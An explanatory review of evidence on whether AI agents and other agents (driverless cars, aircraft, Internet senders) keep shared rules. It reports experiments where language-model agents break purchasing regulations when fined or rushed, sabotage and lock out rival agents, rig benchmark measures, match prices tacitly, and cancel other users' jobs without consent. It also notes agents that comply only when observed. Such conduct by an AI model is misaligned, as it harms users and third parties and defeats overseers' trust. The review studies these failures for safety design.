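A language model could in principle adapt to every new situation instead of keeping to a fixed strategy. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested how far five commercial models do so. Six players started with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player could add 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the final total was below the target of 120 units, an equal share of which was 20 per player, a catastrophe destroyed everyone's savings with a known probability.

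The group does best on average by paying nothing if the probability is below one half, and by reaching the target exactly if it is above one half. When all six players were copies of one model, four of the five models paid about 20 units each at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only lose them money. When asked separately which choice earned more, three models mostly answered correctly, but their payments hardly changed.

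To test whether agents maintain a rule socially, Anagnou and Salge propose removing the agents' means of rewarding or punishing each other and seeing whether the rule disappears. They also object that many experiments supply the agents' motives in the prompt, which can greatly change the result. In the collective-risk game with neutral wording and no risk, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid an average of 18 units, but it paid 0.3 when the prompt added that only its own final cash payoff mattered. Cooperation in a test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will cooperate when its owner writes a different prompt.

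An equal split also leaves no margin for a rule breaker. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed exactly 2 units in almost every round, and groups of six copies always reached the target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When it replaced one of the six Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed slightly more than necessary and could still reach the target with the same shortfall. In safety-proof terms, the tolerated share of rule breakers is zero for a group that contributes exactly the target, and the group can raise that share only by contributing more.

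Huynh and colleagues then used the measured payoffs to calculate which models would spread if agents copied higher earners, and found that the result depended on population size. If the risk of catastrophe is 90% and one of six players skips its last payment, the pool is left at 118 units. The skipper has 22 units left and the others have 20, but each player has only a 10% chance of keeping its units. The skipper's expected payoff is therefore 2.2, higher than the others' 2.0, although all six would have kept 20 if it had paid.

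If those six agents are the whole population, the skipper is the most successful and the others copy it. In a larger population, agents can also copy members of groups that met the target and kept 20 units each. In the calculation for a population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. At 90% risk, the models that selection favoured reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk.

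The advantage of a larger population isn't guaranteed. The result changed when Huynh and colleagues weakened selection or removed one of the models from the list. When Willis and colleagues simulated a collective-risk game, selfish assistants prevailed even in groups of four.

### How many committed agents can overturn a convention

The experiments described so far concern agents that gain something by breaking a rule. Other agents may keep breaking a rule even when they lose by it, because an attacker pays for them or their software can't change. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) measured how many such agents it takes to replace a convention. A convention is a rule that everyone benefits from sharing, though a different rule could have worked just as well.

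In each interaction, two agents drawn at random from the population each chose the letter Q or M. They gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last few interactions. Every agent started with a history in which everyone had used one letter, and then agents that always used the other letter joined the population.

The payoffs alone suggest an invasion barrier of 50%, because the more common letter always earns more. Most of the populations switched at a lower share. Committed agents never change, so each mismatch can convert an ordinary agent to their letter but can't convert them back. The supplement to *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* gives the number of committed agents needed for each model:

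| Model | Population | To replace M | To replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

These populations more often settled on M when they started without a convention. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure, even though they had shown no preference between the letters before they interacted. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this. The figures for Llama 3 aren't strictly comparable with the others, because its agents had shorter memories and the researchers used a different time limit.

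These models are now old, but more recent tests also give widely different thresholds. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), two models abandoned a convention when 20% of agents opposed it, and five needed at least 30%. Two kept the convention at every share tested, and two never formed one. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that the threshold also depends on population size and on which convention the attackers promote.

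Replacing a convention can be harmless if everyone changes at once. If the convention determines which of two robots enters a doorway first, the danger comes from meetings between robots that follow different conventions. Even an attack that fails to replace the convention causes such meetings. If 4 of 24 agents use the new convention, one fewer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's threshold, and the other 20 keep the old one, about 29% of random meetings pair agents with different conventions.

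The threshold can be much lower when some agents have many more contacts than others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 10,000 agents using response patterns measured from four language models. On the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 35% if they had the fewest contacts, 16% if their positions were random, and 3% if they had the most contacts. An attacker who controlled the 300 best-connected agents could therefore change the behaviour of the other 9,700.

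## Experiments on whether AI agents keep rules

Many safety proofs assume that the other agents will comply. Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested this assumption in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), using a rule that costs money to follow. Each of 12 language models acted as a company's purchasing assistant. A colleague asked which of five suppliers should provide printer toner, and a note from the legal department described a state regulation on purchases over $1,000 concerning ISO 14001, an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took seven days to deliver, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and took two days.

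Okamoto and colleagues combined three wordings of the note with four levels of information about fines and ran each combination 25 times per model. Average compliance ranged from 43.5% for GLM 4.7 Flash to 89.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

These averages understate how well agents follow a clear rule, because one of the three wordings described the regulation as not mandatory. When the note required certified suppliers, average compliance ranged from 77% to 100%. Another wording mentioned a regulation without specifying what buyers had to do. The table compares these two wordings for six of the models.

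| Model | Required, no fine mentioned | Required, small fine | Only mentioned, no fine | Only mentioned, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 19% |

With no fine mentioned, Grok complied in every trial when the note used "expects", but in only 8% of trials when it used "recommends". A person might also read "recommends" as optional, so some of these failures are disagreements about what the rule is.

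Most of these models are cheaper or older than the best models of late 2026, but newer models break rules too. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) found violations in 40% of 2,304 runs. The best four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, broke rules in 22% to 24% of their runs. Claude Sonnet 5 broke rules in more than half of its runs and did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. If 22% of the agents in a large group broke the rules, Byzantine agreement would usually still work, but the no-collision result for driving would not apply because it requires every car to comply.

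A model that keeps one kind of rule may break another. In the simulated business tasks of *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), the model GLM-5 broke numerical and similar rules in 2.7% of cases but privacy rules in 41.7%.

### Why naming a fine can lower compliance

In the purchasing experiment, the small fine was $2,400, and the note described an audit as "unlikely but possible". If that means a 20% chance, as Okamoto and colleagues assume, the expected fine is $480. Breaking the rule saves $2,400, so a company that breaks it gains $1,920 on average.

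The theory of punishment therefore predicts that an agent that cares only about money will break the rule when there is no fine or only a small one. When the note required certified suppliers, Gemini 3 Flash complied in every trial with no fine, contrary to the prediction, but in only 34% with the small fine. Compliance rose to 86% when the fine was $4,800 and an audit was "possible", and to 100% when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was "likely".

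Okamoto and colleagues suggest that an agent treats a rule without a fine as an instruction, but treats a fine as the price of breaking the rule and compares it with the savings. They cite a 2000 study in which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents collected their children late more often after daycare centres introduced a fine for lateness.

The fine itself may not have caused the drop. The sentences that introduced it also described an audit as unlikely, so the agent may have responded to the low risk of getting caught. A comparison of different words for the payment gives the price explanation some support. With the medium fine and the vaguer wording, Gemini complied in 64% of trials when the note called the payment a "fine" and in 28% when it called it a "charge". But Gemini complied in 60% of trials when the word was "surcharge", which doesn't fit the pattern,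 and each figure comes from only about 25 trials.

### What agents hear about others

Okamoto and colleagues also added news about another office of the same company. The table averages the results over all 12 models, from tests with the vaguer wording and the small fine.

| News about the other office | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| It used an uncertified supplier and nobody noticed | 30% |
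| It used a certified supplier and passed an audit | 71% |
| It used an uncertified supplier and had to pay a fine | 80% |

Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% after news of the fine. All three messages also contain information about audits, so agents may have been revising their estimate of the risk rather than copying the other office. Either way, one story about a successful violation could reach thousands of agents and lead many of them to break a rule at once, which is a form of correlated deviation.

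An urgent deadline affected compliance more than any news did. With the same wording and fine, none of the 12 models complied in more than 9% of trials when the colleague explained that the certified suppliers would deliver too late. Okamoto and colleagues then instructed the agents to follow all applicable laws whatever a user asked. Compliance returned to 100% for Qwen 3.5 Flash but did not exceed 45% for any other model.

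In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent's explanation mentioned the regulation or its enforcement, so a colleague who read it could have objected. The models with the most silent violations, where the explanation mentioned neither, were among the most compliant, so a high compliance rate doesn't guarantee that the remaining violations are easy to spot.

### Penalties that suit one model and not another

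Letting agents penalize each other can also make them cooperate less. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared people and language-model agents in a public goods game where players could pay to punish each other. By the final round, the option to punish had raised people's contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the agents' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, tested whether a penalty system that is safe for one model is safe for others. Three copies of a model shared 12 units of resources, sometimes equally and sometimes not. Over three rounds, they had to pay a target amount into a common fund. If they were still short at the end, all the remaining agents were eliminated. Five rules determined what happened when they fell short in an earlier round:

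- Nobody is eliminated before the end.
- A randomly chosen agent is eliminated.
- The agents vote on whom to eliminate.
- The poorest agent is eliminated.
- The richest agent is eliminated.

Elimination stands for penalties such as shutting an agent down or cutting its computing budget. Chen combined 19 ways of dividing the resources with 12 targets to make 228 contexts, and ran 33,924 games with seven models. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated under each model's safest and least safe rules.

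| Model | Safest rule | Agents eliminated | Least safe rule | Agents eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | richest | 9% | poorest | 48% |
| GPT-5.1 | nobody before the end | 23% | vote | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | nobody before the end | 0% | poorest | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | nobody before the end | 0% | richest | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | nobody before the end | 0% | richest | 22% |
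| Claude 3.5 Haiku | nobody before the end | 0% | richest | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | nobody before the end | 0% | richest | 58% |

The rule of eliminating the richest agent was the safest for Gemini 3 Pro but the least safe for four other models. A designer who had tested only Gemini 3 Pro would have chosen a bad rule for a group of Claude agents.

Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule in any context. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents could contribute enough together to reach it. But an agent that contributes early risks becoming the poorest, so both may contribute nothing, let the poorest agent be eliminated, and reach the target later.

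In single-round games, groups of GPT-5.1 agents lost their poorest member 81% of the time when the prompt identified the poorest agent as the one at risk, and 22% of the time when Chen removed that information but left the payoffs unchanged. In three-round games without that information, the figure was 65%, because agents could infer the rule from the first elimination.

Chen's experiment shows that agents can follow every rule they are given and still harm one another. It doesn't measure compliance, because the agents couldn't break the elimination rule. The game is also very simple, with three agents that can't communicate.

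Prevention may be more reliable than penalties. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a marketplace of 18 agents, in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly sanctions. The paper's own experiments also support prevention.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

Sometimes agents can't all do what their users want. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of this with several of the company's Claude models. In each test, three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic observed them for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

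With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended when one agent shut the others out by force or didn't end at all.

The 98% figure is encouraging, but it isn't a safety rate, because a truce doesn't undo earlier sabotage. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace.

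The agents reached some truces by agreeing to compare how well their versions performed. In one case, the agent using the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two abandoned their users' instructions. No outcome could have satisfied all three users, so a proof that assumed every agent would carry out its instructions would have relied on an assumption that could not be true.

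### When agents make the same choice

Copies of one model often act alike even when they can't communicate. In one Anthropic experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with repeated requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their payoffs.

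Similar behaviour can help agents keep a harmful rule. In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. Designers can also add variety deliberately. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups running on the model Sol completed an average of 6.00 jobs without help, 7.25 when each agent received a different number in its prompt, and 5.12 when all nine received the same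 number.

### Why a team can be less safe than one agent

Agents that share a goal can still neglect safety. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to compromise. A single agent did all the work in some runs, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

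Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's behaviour is therefore hard to predict from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

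Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it when they did notice. The gap averaged 24 points across all five models and fell to 4 points after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours.

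That adjustment doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. A language model identified the behaviours from the agents' records, and it had information about how well each program had performed. This could have influenced its findings, even though it had to support them with quotations. The same explanation also worked less well for the news recommender.

The problem resembles a set of contracts that are too weak to imply the safety requirement. Each programmer can complete its own part correctly even if nobody has promised that the whole program will catch sepsis. Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. In the best remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became responsible for meeting them, with authority to change anyone's code. With both changes, the share of sepsis cases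 caught rose by 32 percentage points, enough to match single agents.

### When each agent has its own user

A safety lead is harder to appoint when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one of its four environments, the users were researchers who shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

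Many agents did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced better results for the group, so a company that judged agents only by total output might favour the ones that overrode other users.

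In another environment, personal assistants placed a group order or booking, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that completed the order nearly always received a message about the request. But in a third to a half of runs, it placed the order before it had seen the message, so it couldn't have kept a promise to respect the request.

Software could partly fix this. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs, and 45.5% succeeded the second time without any change. When the ordering system refused to complete an order until the agent had read all its messages, 73.1% succeeded. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference, although a lead had helped the teams that shared a computing budget.

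### From a compliance rate to a proof

A single violation disproves the assumption that every agent complies, but a perfect compliance rate in an experiment doesn't prove it. If a model complies in 25 out of 25 trials, its true violation rate could still be as high as 11%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a violation.

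Proofs that use probabilities can make better use of a measured rate, but the rate has to hold in the situations the agents will face, including urgent deadlines and news of other agents' violations.

Average compliance can also be high when most agents sometimes break a rule together. Suppose 100 copies of Gemini 3 Flash run a protocol that tolerates 33 rule breakers. In each run, they all receive the same note requiring certified suppliers, and in one run in ten the note also mentions the small fine. When it does, about 66 agents break the rule. Average compliance is about 93%, but the guarantee fails in one run in ten. If violations were independent and average compliance were the same, more than 33 agents would almost never break the rule in the same run.

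A measured rate can also go out of date, so Chen recommends repeating safety tests whenever the model, prompt, rule or available resources change. Baum, Binkytė and Jahn argue in *Norms at a Price* (2026) that watching an agent comply can't certify that it will comply when unobserved, because an agent that complies only when someone might notice behaves the same way in tests as one that always complies.

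When software can recognise a violation, a designer can block it, as the Airlock does, instead of relying on the measured rate at which agents keep the rule. For example, a purchasing system could reject every large order from an uncertified supplier, whatever the agent recommended. A company may have to rely on measured rates to judge whether the proof's assumption is realistic for agents that belong to someone else.

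## Records from roads, air traffic and the Internet

Driverless cars, airliners and computers on the Internet all operate among agents they don't control. Their records provide evidence that laboratory tests can't, because the other agents are real and have their own reasons to follow the rules or break them.

### Crash records of driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, cars run by the American robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

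| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about 3 crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo counts every crash, regardless of fault. The comparison covers only surface streets because the company has driven too little on freeways. Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare separately. Waymo has driven less than 1% of the 30 billion miles that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought necessary to show a thousandfold improvement, but detecting an improvement of 80% to 95% takes far fewer miles.

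The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, found a smaller advantage in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers counted only the crashes that a person would typically report to the police, using reports that self-driving car companies had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers.

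Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small because Waymo had begun limited operation there only in 2024. Waymo's own figures for Austin now cover 21 million miles and show 84% fewer injury crashes. They don't directly contradict the earlier result, because the two studies cover different kinds of crash.

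IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage. It considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

### Crashes that other drivers cause

Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much smaller for rear-end crashes than for most other types. The table compares Waymo's injury crashes with the number expected from human drivers.

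| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |

Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front but has little control over whether the vehicle behind hits it.

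Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews the 78 crashes involving a driverless Waymo between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Someone ran into a moving Waymo in another way | 12 |
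| Nobody touched the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 72 of the 78 crashes (92%), another road user ran into the Waymo. In half of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. One driver appears to have hit a Waymo on purpose, cutting it off and then reversing into it twice.

Not all of the 72 crashes were the fault of other road users. In some, the Waymo had stopped where stopping was forbidden or had braked for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed. The review also relies on Waymo's own descriptions of the crashes.

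One of the crashes without contact shows that a stationary car can contribute to harm. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV tried to drive around it and collided with a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The case resembles the needless braking that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas raised as an objection to RSS, the driving rules with a no-collision proof.

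### Why a low crash rate doesn't confirm a proof

A single crash in which every vehicle had kept within the limits that RSS assumes would show that the formal model had left something out, such as a slippery road. Other crash records are weaker evidence about the model. Waymo's cars regularly meet drivers who break the RSS rules, and the crashes those drivers cause don't refute the RSS proof. A low crash rate doesn't confirm the proof, because the rate depends on how careful other people are as well as on how the car behaves.

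Waymo also separates its crash record from its safety case, the documented argument that its cars are safe enough for release. The company makes that argument before it deploys new software and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. The remaining 18% fit the view of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that no car can avoid every collision when others break the rules.

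Direct measurements of how well people follow traffic rules are rough. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues analysed four collections of recorded traffic in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024). Between 0.8% and 6.3% of the tracked road users exceeded 14 metres per second, roughly the usual speed limit in cities, and up to 0.42% came within two seconds of a collision. Some of the data contained obvious errors, including speeds of almost 100 metres per second. But even if only 0.1% of drivers came that close to a collision, a car that passed 1,000 drivers a day would meet one of them on most days.

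### Do people exploit cautious cars?

A car that always gives way could encourage other drivers to push in front of it. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this in 25,906 short recordings made by Waymo's cars. They found 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of the Waymo and 3,172 of one cutting in front of another human driver.

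| Cut-ins | In front of a Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |

Drivers cutting in typically left about 2 metres less space in front of a Waymo. They were also travelling faster, but they left less space even at similar speeds.

The smallest gaps, those under 5 metres, were less common in front of a Waymo, which doesn't fit a simple account of drivers exploiting the car. Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations for the overall pattern. Drivers may take advantage of a car that won't contest the gap, or they may trust it to brake smoothly and so see less risk. One way to tell these apart would be to check whether drivers who have learned that the car gives way cut in more often.

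Human drivers don't leave the RSS safe distance in front of one another either. If both cars travel at 50 km/h, RSS with the German motorway values described earlier requires a gap of about 21 metres, more than twice the median gap in either group. The required gap is smaller if the car cutting in is faster, but the typical cut-in still breaks the rule.

Other studies disagree about whether automation itself changes people's behaviour. *In the driver's mind* (2024) found no difference in how people overtook when the oncoming vehicle was automated and when it had a human driver. It notes that drivers did accept shorter gaps in two earlier studies, both of which had told them how the automated vehicle would behave. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews several studies in which people followed automated cars more closely, and one line of evidence that aggressive drivers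 were more willing to exploit them. It also warns that data collected by automated cars may be biased.

In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), one passenger said that other cars cut in because the robotaxi wouldn't compete for a lane. Another said that robotaxis in Wuhan, China, kept braking hard when other cars changed lanes or overtook.

If human drivers gain by cutting in front of cautious cars, more of them could start doing it, much as defectors spread among agents that always cooperate. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep at least 2 metres of extra space. This would restore some of the lost margin but also give other drivers more room to cut in.

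### How two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

Airliners rely on one another for safety when air traffic control fails to keep them apart. Each carries a Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a unit that can tell its pilots to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains the system in *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, its account of a collision in 2002. Above 20,000 feet, the system works as follows:

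1. Each unit sends radio signals to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, direction and altitude.
2. When another aircraft is about 48 seconds from its closest approach, the unit warns the pilots to look for it.
3. At about 35 seconds, the unit tells them to climb or descend. The two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.
4. The pilots should reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds, without waiting for a controller's permission.

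The unit that chooses a direction first sends its choice to the other aircraft's unit, which then chooses the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the higher identification number changes its choice. This rule works because both units apply it the same way.

A rough calculation shows that the protection can still work if one crew ignores its instruction, but not if that crew does the opposite. At 1,500 feet per minute, an aircraft climbs or descends 25 feet per second. If two aircraft start at the same altitude and both crews respond after five seconds, with 30 seconds left before the closest approach, each moves 750 feet in opposite directions and they pass 1,500 feet apart. If one crew does nothing, they still pass 750 feet apart. If one crew goes the wrong way at the same speed, both aircraft move in the same direction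 and stay at the same altitude.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed near Überlingen. A single controller in Zurich was handling them while using another workstation to guide a late arrival. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

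| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent to the controller |
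| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend when TCAS issued an instruction to climb. A copilot pointed out the conflict, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

BFU concluded that the Tupolev's descent, which the controller had instructed, would have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't also directed the Boeing to descend. The table gives approximate vertical separations for the four combinations, using the Tupolev's actual descent of about 1,100 feet and a standard response to TCAS in the cases that didn't occur.

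| | Boeing descends, as TCAS instructed | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev climbs, as TCAS instructed | 1,500 feet | 750 feet |
| Tupolev descends, as the controller instructed | 0 feet | 1,100 feet |

The aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS, or if both had followed only the controller, who did not tell the Boeing to change altitude. The danger arose because the crews followed different rules, as the robots did in the doorway example.

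Neither crew was acting selfishly or ignoring its training. The Tupolev's flight manual put controllers' instructions first and described TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's operator trained its pilots on clear FAA guidance to follow TCAS. International rules were inconsistent, with one document forbidding pilots to manoeuvre against a TCAS instruction and another letting them use their own judgement. The equipment manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that the controller had priority.

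The controller couldn't see the conflict between the instructions, because the equipment didn't send TCAS instructions to the ground automatically. He also missed the Boeing crew's report, which overlapped with a call from the late arrival. Maintenance work had disabled a visual alarm that would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, had received an alarm and tried to phone Zurich three times, but nobody answered.

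### New rules and reversed instructions

Two Japan Airlines jets had already nearly collided in January 2001, after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend although TCAS had told it to climb. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for aviation, changed its procedures in November 2003, more than a year after Überlingen, to require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with a controller's. A rule that already existed in 2002 forbids controllers from trying to change the flight path of an aircraft whose crew has reported a TCAS instruction.

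The new priority gives every crew the same rule but doesn't guarantee that every crew will follow it, so engineers also changed what TCAS does when one crew doesn't comply. A reversal changes an instruction to climb into one to descend, or vice versa. At Überlingen, TCAS could have switched the Boeing's instruction to a climb once it was clear that the Tupolev was descending.

Both aircraft had version 7 of TCAS, which could reverse its instructions in some situations, but not when two aircraft with coordinated instructions stayed within about 100 feet of each other vertically. The jets at Überlingen descended almost together. BFU prints their recorded altitudes in steps of 128 feet, and until the collision the two altitudes never differ by more than one step.

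Version 7.1 fixes this by monitoring whether aircraft are moving as instructed. If one crew goes the wrong way, the units reverse both instructions. The compliant crew then moves away from the other aircraft, and the new instruction to the other crew matches what that crew is already doing. The European Union required this version on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

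Reversals make the protection less dependent on the other crew, but they need time to work. Ten seconds before the collision, the Boeing was descending at about 2,600 feet per minute, and it would have had to stop descending before it could climb. A crew that changes its mind during a reversal can also cause trouble by obeying the old instruction instead of the new one. Airbus has made such errors less likely with an autopilot that can carry out TCAS instructions.

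### How Internet senders share a link

Unlike a pilot, who gains nothing by steering towards another aircraft, a computer on the Internet can gain by ignoring a shared rule. Computers send data in small packets, which pass through a series of routers. If packets arrive at a router faster than the next link can carry them, they wait in a queue. Once the queue is full, the router discards new arrivals, and their senders have to resend them.

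Van Jacobson's *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) describes how, in October 1986, the speed of a connection between two sites in Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. Senders responded to delays and losses by sending packets again, often while the originals were still in a queue. The copies made the queues longer, which caused more losses and more copies, a cycle engineers call congestion collapse.

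Jacobson's remedy had each sender treat a lost packet as a sign of congestion. A sender limits how many packets it has in transit. It raises the limit by about one packet per round trip, the time it takes for a packet to reach its destination and a reply to return, and halves the limit when it detects a loss.

This rule also makes senders share a link fairly. Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain proved in 1989 that senders move towards equal shares if they add a fixed amount to their rate when a link is free and cut it by a fixed proportion when the link is congested. Suppose a link carries 100 packets per round trip, and sender A transmits 80 while sender B transmits 20. After a loss, they halve their rates to 40 and 10. Each then adds one packet per round trip, so after 25 round trips they transmit 65 and 35. The next cycle brings them to 57.5 and 42.5, and each further cycle halves the difference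 again.

The proof assumes that both senders follow the rule. If A keeps transmitting 80 packets whatever happens, the link stays congested until B has cut back to about 20. A then keeps 80% of the capacity, so it gains by breaking the rule and B loses.

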